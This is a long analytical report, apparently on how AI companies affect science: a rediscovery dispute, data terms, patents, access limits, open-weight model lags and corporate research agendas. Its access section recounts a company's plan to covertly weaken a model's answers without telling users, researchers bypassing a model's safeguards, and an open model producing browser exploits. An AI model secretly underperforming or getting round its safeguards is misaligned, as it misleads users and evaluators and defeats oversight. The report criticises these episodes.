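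An auditor could also test the model itself by disconnecting Mythos 5, the Claude model in the study, from the internet and asking what lies beside this enzyme in jumbo phages, without showing it the DNA. If a version trained before the announcement described the repeats, it must have learned about them from another source. The auditor could also repeat the search with an older model whose training ended before the Copenhagen team told Claude about the repeats. If that model flagged ART too, Claude did not need the team's notes. If it failed, that might only be because older models are worse at biology.

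In the session transcripts from Yoon and colleagues, Claude recognizes the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The researchers traced this to signals inside Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence that the model can spot such a pattern without having read about it. But the same signals would presumably respond if it had, so they don't rule out that prior reading influenced which candidates Claude flagged as interesting. A stronger experiment would put invented repeats beside unrelated enzymes and count how often the agents flagged them.

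The other route requires different records. The full prompt would show whether anyone told the agents to look at jumbo phages or repeats, and access logs would show whether any employee had opened the Copenhagen team's chats. The team would have to produce its dated drafts, and its conversations with Claude could help by showing what it knew and when.

By mid-October no outsider had been able to compare the two sides' evidence. Anthropic posted its preprint to bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers, on October 11, but peer reviewers assess the biology and do not inspect a company's customer records. Based on the public evidence, independent rediscovery is the most likely explanation. A false denial would also have been very risky for a company that was about to sell shares and that depends on customers trusting it with their data.

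### A supplier that is also a rival

Mestre's worry would be reasonable even if Claude had used nothing from Copenhagen, because Anthropic sells a tool to biologists and competes with some of them for discoveries. Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)* advertises the tool with a testimonial from Xaira, a company that uses AI to design medicines. The Allen Institute, a nonprofit research center, is working with Anthropic on AI agents for its own biology research.

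In August, Anthropic also used Claude to design binders, small proteins that latch onto a target, as many drugs do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Claude chose where on each target to bind and ran existing open-source design programs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports using up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time over 48 hours, which would cost up to $37,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. A university group could afford one such run but probably not dozens, while the company that owns the model can keep running them.

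A supplier can gain an advantage without copying anyone's draft. If many customers suddenly ask about one family of enzymes, the supplier could guess where to look from the number of questions alone. It may also keep its best model for its own scientists, or give them computing time that customers would have to wait for. A university would struggle to prove any of this, because the evidence is on the supplier's computers.

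There is a precedent in retail. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own goods there. The European Commission objected that Amazon was using other sellers' private data to compete with them. In December 2022, Amazon agreed to stop using that data in its retail business and to have an independent trustee monitor its compliance.

Separating the data is the obvious first safeguard for AI companies too, and Anthropic says it already keeps its biologists away from user transcripts. But the separation is harder to maintain because the company built, in its words, "a single team working on everything from training Claude in biology" to running experiments. If customers' chats ever entered the biology training data, the people with the strongest interest in them would be on the team doing the training. A rule against reading individual transcripts also may not cover summaries of what customers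 ask about.

An independent audit can test whether a company keeps its promise. The auditor would need to see the training data and access records, not just the written policy, and would need permission to publish a failure. Audits are expensive and auditors usually check samples, so they are better at finding a routine practice than a single employee who opened one file.

Access logs that customers can read would help with the single file. Google Cloud already offers some business customers a record of when its staff open their data and why. If Anthropic gave Mestre such a record, he could check for himself whether anyone had looked. Access logs don't show what was used for training, so a company would also have to tell customers which of their conversations it had used to train which model.

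A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs none of these promises, because its questions stay on those computers. The group gives up some capability and has to maintain the machines, but that may be worthwhile when a doctorate could depend on the draft.

### What the contracts promise

At the end of 2025, the standard terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were fairly similar. Companies revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

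| Company | Who owns the outputs | Training on consumer chats | Training on business and education accounts | Rival models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The user | Yes, unless the user opts out | No, unless the customer opts in | Users may not develop competing models with the outputs |
| Anthropic | The user | Yes, if the user leaves the training setting on | No, unless the customer opts in | Users may not build competing products or train competing models |
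| Google | Google claims no ownership | Yes, unless the user turns off saved activity | No, without permission | Users may not develop competing models with the Gemini API |

The type of account therefore matters more than the company. A university license such as ChatGPT Edu or Claude for Education excludes conversations from training by default. A doctoral student who pays for a personal subscription is on consumer terms, even if every conversation is about university work. Google's free developer access is similar to a consumer account in this respect, and Google staff may read some of the material. Rating an answer can also send the conversation to the company as feedback.

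Anthropic generally did not train on consumer chats until August 2025, when it changed its consumer terms to allow training with users' permission. Its denial to Mestre was a claim about what it had done, and it went further than those terms required. Readers cannot confirm the denial from the terms, which would have allowed training on a private account with the setting on.

Owning an output is also worth less than it sounds. A company can give the user only the rights it has, and it has no rights in a plain fact. OpenAI's terms warn that other users may receive similar answers. Two laboratories that ask the same question may both get the same protein as a suggestion, and both would own the answer.

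The ban on competing models affects science more directly. A laboratory may use Claude to study proteins, but if it trained an open assistant for biologists on Claude's answers, Anthropic could argue that the assistant competed with Claude. The bans concern the AI service, so they do not appear to stop customers from making a drug that competes with one of the supplier's.

### Who counts as the inventor

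Patent law determines whether anyone can own an invention based on a model's answer, while ownership of the answer itself depends on a contract. In the United States, a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) that only a human can be an inventor. The inventor must also have conceived the invention, which means having formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention.

In February 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office told examiners to ask whether a person had contributed significantly to an AI-assisted invention, using a test that courts had developed for human co-inventors. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The new guidance, which does not bind the courts, treats AI as an instrument, like laboratory equipment or a database, and applies the ordinary test of conception to the person who used it.

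Suppose a university group studies a disease that scars the lungs. It gives a commercial model its unpublished data on gene activity, and the model generates the hypothesis that an overactive protein causes the scarring. The group blocks the protein in mice, and the scarring stops.

Under the standard terms, the model's owner has no claim on this result. The group's university probably has one, because researchers usually sign their inventions over to their employer. If federal grants paid for the work, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets the university keep the patent and gives the government a license to use it.

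But the university may have little to patent. The protein's role in the disease is a fact of nature, which nobody can own. The university could try to patent treating the disease with any drug that blocks the protein. The University of Rochester did something similar after its scientists worked on COX-2, an enzyme that some painkillers target. It sued the maker of Celebrex and lost in 2004 because its patent did not describe a compound that would work.

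The group therefore needs a molecule. If its chemists think of one and use the model to predict how well it binds, they are the inventors, much as if they had used a microscope. If they ask for a drug and the model returns a complete structure that works unchanged, it is hard to say any of them conceived it. The patent office normally accepts the inventors named on an application, so the problem may surface only years later, when a rival accused of infringement demands to see the group's chats with the model. A careful group would record what its members thought of and what the model suggested.

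The group's position changes if the model company sends its own scientists to help. A company scientist who contributes to the idea of the molecule is a joint inventor. In the United States, each co-owner of a patent may use or license the whole invention without paying the others, unless a contract provides otherwise, so the university should agree on terms with the company before the work starts.

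These rules give Anthropic a reason to credit Claude less for a discovery, because the more credit Claude gets, the harder it will be to name a human inventor. ART is a natural system, so nobody can patent it as it stands, but a gene editor engineered from it might qualify. The people who designed that editor would have a good claim to be its inventors, but if a company had advertised the design as Claude's own work, its opponents could use that as evidence against the claim.

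Independence could also matter legally. Since 2013 the United States has given a patent to the first inventor to file, and an earlier publication by someone else usually blocks a later application. It doesn't if the publisher got the subject matter "directly or indirectly" from the inventor and the inventor files within a year of the publication. If the Copenhagen team had a patentable idea that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, the team's right to a US patent might depend on how the idea reached Anthropic. No court appears to have decided whether learning an idea through a model's training counts as getting it from the inventor.

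### Taking a share of discoveries

Model companies could ask for a share in their customers' discoveries. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, raised this possibility in January 2026, when she wrote that licensing, agreements based on intellectual property and prices tied to results would share in the value created as AI moved into fields such as drug discovery. She was describing future business models, and OpenAI's standard terms gave it no such share. To get one, OpenAI would need a separate agreement with each customer, like those Isomorphic Labs already makes with drug companies.

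Such a deal can help a group that has little money. Suppose a project costs $10 million, including $1 million for the model, and has an expected income of $10.6 million. If the supplier charges the full price and also takes 10% of the income, the group receives $9.54 million and expects to lose $460,000, so it will not start. If the supplier waives the $1 million bill in return for its 10%, the group expects a profit of $540,000, only $60,000 less than if it paid the bill and kept all the income. It also loses $1 million less if the project earns nothing.

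The disadvantage for public science is that a share gives the supplier a reason to favor projects whose results can be turned into private profit. It would give away computing time for a cancer drug and charge full price for a survey of soil bacteria. It would also need to know what its customers had found and keep records of how they found it, information that scientists like Mestre would rather it did not have.

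Biologists have faced such claims before. In the 1990s DuPont wanted rights in products that scientists developed with two tools it controlled: OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and Cre-lox, a method for altering genes in selected tissues. At the end of the decade, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academic researchers use both without such claims. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found that research building on the affected mice then increased, drew in new researchers and became more varied. This suggests that universities should resist giving companies a share in discoveries as a standard condition of access, although a voluntary deal for a particular project can still make sense.

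### What an enclosure of science would take

Some scientists think AI companies have already taken a share of everyone's work. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares them to English landowners who fenced off common land between about 1600 and 1800. Villagers had held rights to graze animals and gather wood there, but enclosure turned the land into private property and ended a way of life. Williams, who works at the Center for Astrophysics in Massachusetts, accepts that the villagers had been desperately poor and that enclosure sometimes brought the economic gains its supporters promised, but still calls it theft.

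The scientific literature is a commons in the sense that people share it and mostly produce it outside the market. Williams draws on the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, who argued in 2002 that loosely organized groups can produce some kinds of knowledge more efficiently than companies. Such groups have to guard against people who take without giving back and people whose contributions make things worse. Williams thinks AI brings both problems, because companies train on the commons and sell the result, while their users flood journals, Wikipedia and software projects with bad contributions.

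Williams argues that AI companies are turning shared wealth into private gain, but concedes that "in a limited view, the existing commons are left untouched", since copying an article does not remove it from the library. The companies hope for revenues in the trillions of dollars, while the people who wrote the training material have received a few billion at most, mostly from Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors.

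That is a reasonable complaint about fairness, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost access to knowledge. The size of the unfairness is also uncertain. Kandpal and Raffel calculate that paying people to write the training data would cost more than everything else that goes into a model, and Williams infers from this that the data is responsible for most of a model's value. The inference is doubtful because replacing an input can cost far more than the value it adds. A model is also worth nothing without computing power, but that doesn't mean the chips create all of its value.

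The enclosure argument is stronger for things that people cannot share so easily. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of how communities can govern AI, contrasts knowledge with frontier compute, which is much harder to share. Anyone may still download the sequences that Claude searched, but few can have 949 agents read them in a day, so the ability to find something in them first has become more unequal.

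Only one group can be the first to report a repeat array in a public database. A company that searches the databases faster than anyone else takes credit that other scientists would have earned, even though every sequence remains available. Society may still gain by learning about the enzyme sooner. The loss falls on those scientists, and it extends to the public only if fewer people then enter the field or build the databases.

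Reviewers' time is scarce too, and the evidence of harm here is clear. Williams cites a count of more than 10,000 untrustworthy biomedical articles published in 2025. An editor who spends an afternoon rejecting an AI-generated paper has less time for good ones, and the companies that sell the tools do not pay for the editor's time. This resembles pollution more than enclosure, since nobody acquires that time, but it could damage the commons more than the training did.

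The commons can also shrink because people stop adding to it. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, found that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about a quarter within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it. Programmers still got answers, but fewer of those answers became public. If scientists likewise discuss their early ideas with a model instead of at a seminar, companies will hold a growing record of how research is done that other scientists cannot read.

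The comparison with enclosure fits unpublished work best, because a company that used such work would gain something the researchers had not yet chosen to share. There is no good evidence that Anthropic used the Copenhagen team's unpublished work, but Mestre has decided to stop using Claude, according to *Media Monitor*. English villagers had no such choice about the common, though stopping still puts him at a disadvantage because other biologists will keep using the tool.

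## Who may use the strongest models

Mario Rodríguez Mestre chose to stop using Claude, but more often the company decides what a scientist may do with its model. In June 2026, Anthropic made one such decision in a way users could not have noticed.

### Weaker answers without notice

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card describing the model's abilities and safety tests. On page 13, Anthropic disclosed that it would limit how well Fable 5 helped people build frontier language models. For example, it would limit help with setting up pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), spreading training over many computers, and designing AI chips.

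Fable 5 also had filters for biology and hacking, which openly passed risky requests to an older model. For work on frontier models, Fable 5 itself would answer, but Anthropic would make the answer worse by altering the prompt or adjusting the model, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to Willison (2026), who quotes the original wording.

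Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers, whose models might be as dangerous as its own but have weaker safeguards. Its terms already barred customers from using Claude to develop competing models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical limit would also work against the people most willing to break those terms. The limit would also have protected Anthropic's lead, so outsiders could not easily separate the safety reason from the commercial one.

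Researchers objected within hours. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling" and called Anthropic anti-science. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Will Brown of the startup Prime Intellect said it sounded as if Anthropic trusted nobody else to do AI research, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

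The secrecy would also have made test results unreliable. Suppose a university tests Fable 5 on 100 AI engineering tasks, and the full model would complete 80. If hidden limits cut that to 50, the university would publish a score of 50%, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell that it was too low. If each weakened answer carried a notice, the university could exclude those tasks.

Late on June 10, Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that Fable 5 would now visibly pass such requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* points out that the restriction itself stayed.

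Some critics therefore still objected to the limits. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, warned that they would affect people developing AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic replies, in effect, that its filters narrowly target frontier language models and should not affect most AI research. But a biologist training a very large protein model also has to spread the work over many chips, so a filter might not reliably distinguish that work from training a language model.

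Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group fast.ai, argued that a company that wants to slow AI down should stop using its own best model for AI research and let everyone else use it. He reasoned that the frontier could not advance then. But a rival could use the best model to build a better one. Howard's stronger point is that Anthropic's staff may use the full model for work that Anthropic restricts for others, which widens the company's lead.

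Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, sees the episode as a sign of a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may do advanced research. He argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that Anthropic's error was that "they assumed the decision was theirs to make", rather than the particular policy. Sellers normally decide what their products will do, so his objection has force only if scientists have no adequate alternative. That depends on how many companies restrict access and how good the other models are.

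### How companies and governments limit access

The strictest limit is not to release a model at all. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that only its own staff could run, despite AGMAI's request to stop testing hard problems on private models.

Developers give other models only to selected partners, sometimes just for days. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Google DeepMind gave partners its Gemini 4 Argon model on September 30 and released it to the public on October 13. Anthropic has restricted its Mythos models since April. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current version is available only to vetted organizations that work on cybersecurity or the life sciences, which pay $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output.

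Everyone else gets Fable with its filters, which also catch harmless questions. In June, a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the filter sent the question to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The consultancy IntuitionLabs reports that an update in August cut such diversions in biology by about 85%. Fable 5.1 still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design when Anthropic thought the answers could be used for harm as well as good.

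The filters now have little effect on most scientists' work. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable 5.2 with its safeguards and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The filters may hinder virologists or security researchers far more, because a large drop in one field can have little effect on an average over many.

Price also limits access, though less than one might expect. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for the model, a quarter of the price of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's enzyme search processed 215.6 million tokens. Depending on the mix of input and output, a search of that size would cost between $1,700 and $8,600 with Mythos and between $430 and $2,200 with Kimi. Many university groups could afford one such search, but hardly any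 could afford a run like OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost millions.

Anthropic lowers the price for some scientists. Its *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offers 10,000 one-year subscriptions, free for standard use and $15 a month for five times the usage, and says the company intends to offer many more. The world has roughly nine million researchers, so the first round covers about 0.1% of them. Each subscription is also shorter than a doctorate.

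Governments can exclude people by nationality. On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. The government was concerned because Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic later trained a better filter.

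According to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*, the government lifted the order after some weeks, but at first only approved US organizations regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic's terms for Mythos 5.2 require vetting and do not mention nationality. Companies also exclude countries on their own initiative. In September 2025, Anthropic barred customers that are more than half owned by companies from places it does not serve, such as China.

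Restricting access by nationality suits science badly because researchers from different countries often work in the same laboratory. Under the June order as written, an American professor could have used Fable 5, but a Canadian student in the same laboratory could not.

### The case for restriction

The danger in biology is the best reason for these limits. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to work out, with the model's help, how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were generalists and three were specialists in plant disease, two of them world-leading. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility.

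The trial had only six pairs. If all had been equally able, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance a fifth of the time, so the trial does not show that they were better. But they would normally have done much worse, and the trial showed no sign of that. Although the task was defensive, a model that can stand in for a rare specialist could also do so for an attacker.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It found the model poor at open-ended invention and at recovering from serious errors, but still thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help a well-funded group.

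With stakes like these, a company can reasonably accept many false alarms. Suppose scientists lose a million hours a year to filters, worth $100 million, and an engineered pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The filters would be worthwhile if they lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by more than one in 100,000. But nobody can measure a change that small. The same calculation could justify almost any filter, so it supports caution but offers little help in deciding which questions a model should refuse.

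Cyberattacks leave more evidence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model took security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and turned them into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, on six versions of the browser. People called that month "Black October" because so many critical software flaws were disclosed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert, who had criticized Anthropic's hidden limits in June, wondered whether he had underestimated the danger.

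Uren (2026) draws the opposite lesson from such models, arguing that their progress makes the debate over Mythos moot. If attackers can download something nearly as good, restricting Mythos mainly inconveniences honest people. But CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI, found GLM-5.3's predecessor significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A lead of several months is useful if defenders get the stronger model first and use the time to fix flaws. The same lead is less useful in biology, where developing a vaccine or getting laboratories to screen orders for synthetic DNA can take years.

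Limited computing capacity is a better reason to limit how much each person uses a model than to limit who may use it. Two scientists can't use the same hour of chip time, so someone has to ration it. Anthropic ran short of capacity in the third quarter of 2026 and could not have given every university 949 agents at once.

### Who qualifies and who decides

A trusted-access scheme lets a developer release a dangerous ability to some users, rather than to everyone or nobody. Anthropic has two, the Life Sciences Verification Program and the Cyber Verification Program. When it introduced Mythos 5, Anthropic said it wanted its biology users to be vetted and to have specific beneficial purposes. The life sciences program was invitation-only at first, according to IntuitionLabs, but researchers can now apply.

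Cheaper access has separate conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* is open to academic and nonprofit research institutions, and a single scientist can sign up. Biologists on this plan must still pass the vetting to use Mythos. A scientist at a small company qualifies for Mythos in principle but not for the discount, and someone without an institution will probably struggle to get either.

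Anthropic also gives researchers free credits. Its *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) names 20 foundations, institutions and research groups as partners. If a foundation picks the projects, the people choosing know the field and do not sell the model. But Anthropic still chooses the foundations and decides how much to give.

Anthropic decides who may use Mythos, much as Google decides who gets AlphaFold 3's weights. Anthropic knows the model best and would bear much of the blame for an attack that used it. It also has a conflict of interest, because its drug program, described in Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), may compete with an applicant's work. There is no evidence that Anthropic has refused anyone for that reason, but a rejected applicant would have no way to find out.

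Vetted users also accept monitoring. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from Mythos for 30 days by default, to look for misuse. Fable 5 came with a similar condition, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of it. A biologist worried about unpublished work would have the same objection. Anthropic plans a system that stores the prompts and answers on the customer's own computers and checks them there automatically, which would solve most of the problem.

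Konwinski says, correctly, that medicine and aviation became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But both also require licenses, and a better lesson from them is that the maker of an aircraft does not decide who may fly it. Similarly, a laboratory in the United States that wants to keep certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with a federal program. The program publishes its rules and the list of pathogens and toxins it covers, and those it refuses can appeal.

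A public body could run access to Mythos on the same lines. It would need staff who understand the models, and it might be no more careful than the company. The Commerce Department's order in June took Fable 5 away from every scientist in the world, most of whom had nothing to do with the government's concern. An independent panel to review refusals would be a smaller step, and would remove the worst of the conflict without requiring a government to approve each biologist.

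### Repeating a study after the model changes

Scientists trust a result partly because someone else can repeat the work. Suppose a team reports in March that a model correctly interpreted 60 of 100 medical scans, and a second team gets 45 of 100 in December. If both used the same model in the same way, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so one team probably made a mistake. If the company changed the model in between, both teams may be right, and the second result can't be used to check the first.

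Companies change their models by retiring old versions, adjusting default settings, and updating filters. In one small case, Fable 5 treated Understanding AI's question about protein as dangerous on a Wednesday and answered it normally soon afterwards. A refusal rate published that Wednesday would soon have been out of date.

Earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed Claude Code, its programming tool, and made it worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that users had got used to performance that once impressed them. Either way, researchers who depended on consistent results had a problem. With a saved copy of the old system, they could have run the same tasks on both versions and found out within an afternoon whether the tool had got worse.

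Withdrawal is worse because it also stops work under way. A laboratory that began a study with Fable 5 on June 10 had two days to finish it before the model became unavailable for weeks. Switching to another model would have meant starting again, because data from the two models would not have been comparable.

How much restricted access to a model hinders the checking of a study depends on what the study claims. If a model suggests a protein and a laboratory shows that it works, other laboratories can test the protein without the model. But if the claim is that the model can suggest such proteins, or that doctors make better decisions with its help, the model is part of the experiment, and researchers need access to it to repeat the work.

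Companies reduce the problem by selling dated versions that they promise not to alter, though they eventually retire these too. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Replication therefore remains possible in principle, but an outsider would need Anthropic to run the old model. Researchers can record the version, the settings, the date and all the answers, so that others can check the analysis even if they can't repeat the experiment. Others can repeat it without asking the developer only if the model's weights are downloadable.

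### How far open-weight models fill the gap

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed models on December 3, 2026. Raschka, an AI researcher, measured the gap from the day a public closed model first reached the open model's score on the Progress Index, which is designed for comparing models over time and comes from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

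The leading open model in December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already done that well 93 days before. Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 368 by then. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. American scientists whose institutions will not use Chinese models therefore face a gap of about six months.

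Epoch AI found a larger gap in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used a version of Epoch AI's capabilities index that combines results from cybersecurity tests. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 160. Mantell and Stewart explain that this falls between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The comparison dates from October, so GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

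Britain's AI Security Institute got a similar result from its own tests. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Part of the gap in hacking ability may be deliberate. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at writing working attacks before publishing the weights (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Developers of open models have to take precautions before release because they can't take the weights back.

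The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, on purpose or by accident, and if developers of open models do so more, public tests understate the gap. Private tests may also measure different skills. Either way, Raschka's three months is probably nearer the low end of the lag for a scientist with an unusual problem.

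Neither Raschka's estimate nor Epoch AI's includes models that companies keep entirely to themselves, because outsiders cannot test them. Epoch AI's does include Claude Mythos Preview, which only partners could use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company's internal model is four months ahead of its public one, a mathematician with the best open model is about seven months behind the company's own staff, who are most likely to settle a famous conjecture first.

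A three-month gap matters little to most research, which takes years. A historian transcribing letters or a chemist sorting old data can do very well with Kimi. The gap matters most when researchers are competing to be first with a result, and for problems that only the newest models can solve.

Anyone may download Kimi, but few can run it. Its predecessor, built on the same base, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Even at half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which requires 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running those chips all year at $3 an hour each would cost about $470,000. A department could share that cost, pay a hosting firm per question, or use publicly funded computers where they exist. Using a hosting firm costs much less but gives up some of the privacy and permanence that make open weights attractive to scientists.

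## What corporate laboratories study and what they publish

Researchers who study AI itself depend on companies for access to models and for many of the papers on how models behave and whether they are safe. The companies also decide which of their results outsiders can read.

### What companies and universities study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the published work of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with that of six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The sample has 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The study classes 1,178 of these as research on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities.

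The study's researchers searched OpenAlex, an open index of research, for terms such as "language model" in titles and abstracts, and added papers from the websites of OpenAI and Anthropic. A second search, for words such as "bias" and "testing", picked out possible safety papers. An OpenAI model then checked the titles and abstracts, rejected about two-thirds of the papers, and sorted the rest into eight categories. The researchers credited each institution in proportion to its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. By this count, the companies published 1,527 papers on generative AI and the universities published 3,578.

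A slightly larger share of the companies' papers were on safety, 16% against 12% for the universities. The companies' safety work was mostly on alignment (making a model behave as people intend) and on testing models, usually before release. Work on ethics and bias came mainly from the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words linked to high-stakes uses and risks, such as "hospital" and "misinformation". They found these words in 67 corporate papers (4% of all corporate papers on generative AI) and 217 academic papers (6% of all academic ones). The table gives the number in each area, with shares calculated from the totals above.

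| Area | Corporate papers | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Behavior, such as flattery and persuasion | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Commerce, such as advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
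| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these subjects, but by the same standard, universities neglect them almost as much. The two groups differ more in individual areas. Relative to their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy and about a third as much on misinformation. At the universities' rate, companies would have published about 23 papers on misinformation instead of 8.

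This roughly fits appropriability, the idea that companies favor research whose benefits they can capture. A customer who catches a model inventing a legal case may cancel the subscription, so fixing the fault protects the company's income. But misinformation mostly harms people who never paid for the model. Flattery fits less clearly, because it can keep users coming back. Companies and universities devoted the same small share of their papers to behavior, and none of the papers covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

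### What a count of papers cannot show

The search missed papers that don't use its search terms in their titles and abstracts. The sample also includes only an earlier version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, one of the most cited papers on alignment, so it omits the later version's 13,000 citations.

Unpublished work is a more serious gap. OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records of how people use their chatbots, so they are best placed to study addiction and may be doing so privately. Six papers on behavior could mean that the companies have done little research or have kept most of it private. Users may be better off in the second case, because a company can fix its own product without publishing, but other scientists and companies learn nothing in either case.

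A company's reasons for choosing its topics also cannot be inferred from topic shares. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy that treats the model itself as a possible cause of catastrophe, which draws attention away from everyday products. Either would produce much the same count, as would convenience, since a researcher can test a model in a laboratory far faster than follow a thousand patients.

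Some evidence suggests that profit is not the whole explanation. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a study of 424 web articles and 180 publications by OpenAI, finds that safety and risk dominated both and that ethics was marginal throughout. The collection goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI had almost no products to sell.

The narrow agenda extends well beyond companies. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counts 2,182 safety papers published from 2020 to 2025 and finds that three subjects account for 72% of them: how models work internally, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. About 94% of the papers relied on automated measurements, compared with 69% of papers on AI ethics. Hardly any dealt directly with the catastrophes that safety researchers give as the reason for their field, although a paper on training methods can be meant to help prevent catastrophes without mentioning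 them.

Universities may have followed companies into these subjects. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as neglected risks, calls this "academic research capture" and attributes it to the industry's money, computing power and ability to hire away talent. That is plausible, since so much model building has moved to companies, but the paper acknowledges that its list of causes rests heavily on its authors' perception.

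Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders access to records from products in use. Academics with verified identities would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that cooperated would get some protection from lawsuits. Researchers could then measure how often a chatbot flatters people, without having to wait for its maker to publish. Many of these records are private conversations, so the samples would need strong privacy protection. A biologist like Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who worried about Anthropic's staff seeing unpublished work, would probably not want rival academics to see it either.

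### Money, free computing and joint posts

Companies also influence outside research. They can pay for it directly, as OpenAI did for a study of how businesses use AI. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paid two of the study's five authors, both academics, and employed the other three. Readers tend to take an academic's name on a paper as a sign of independence, so they need to know about the payment.

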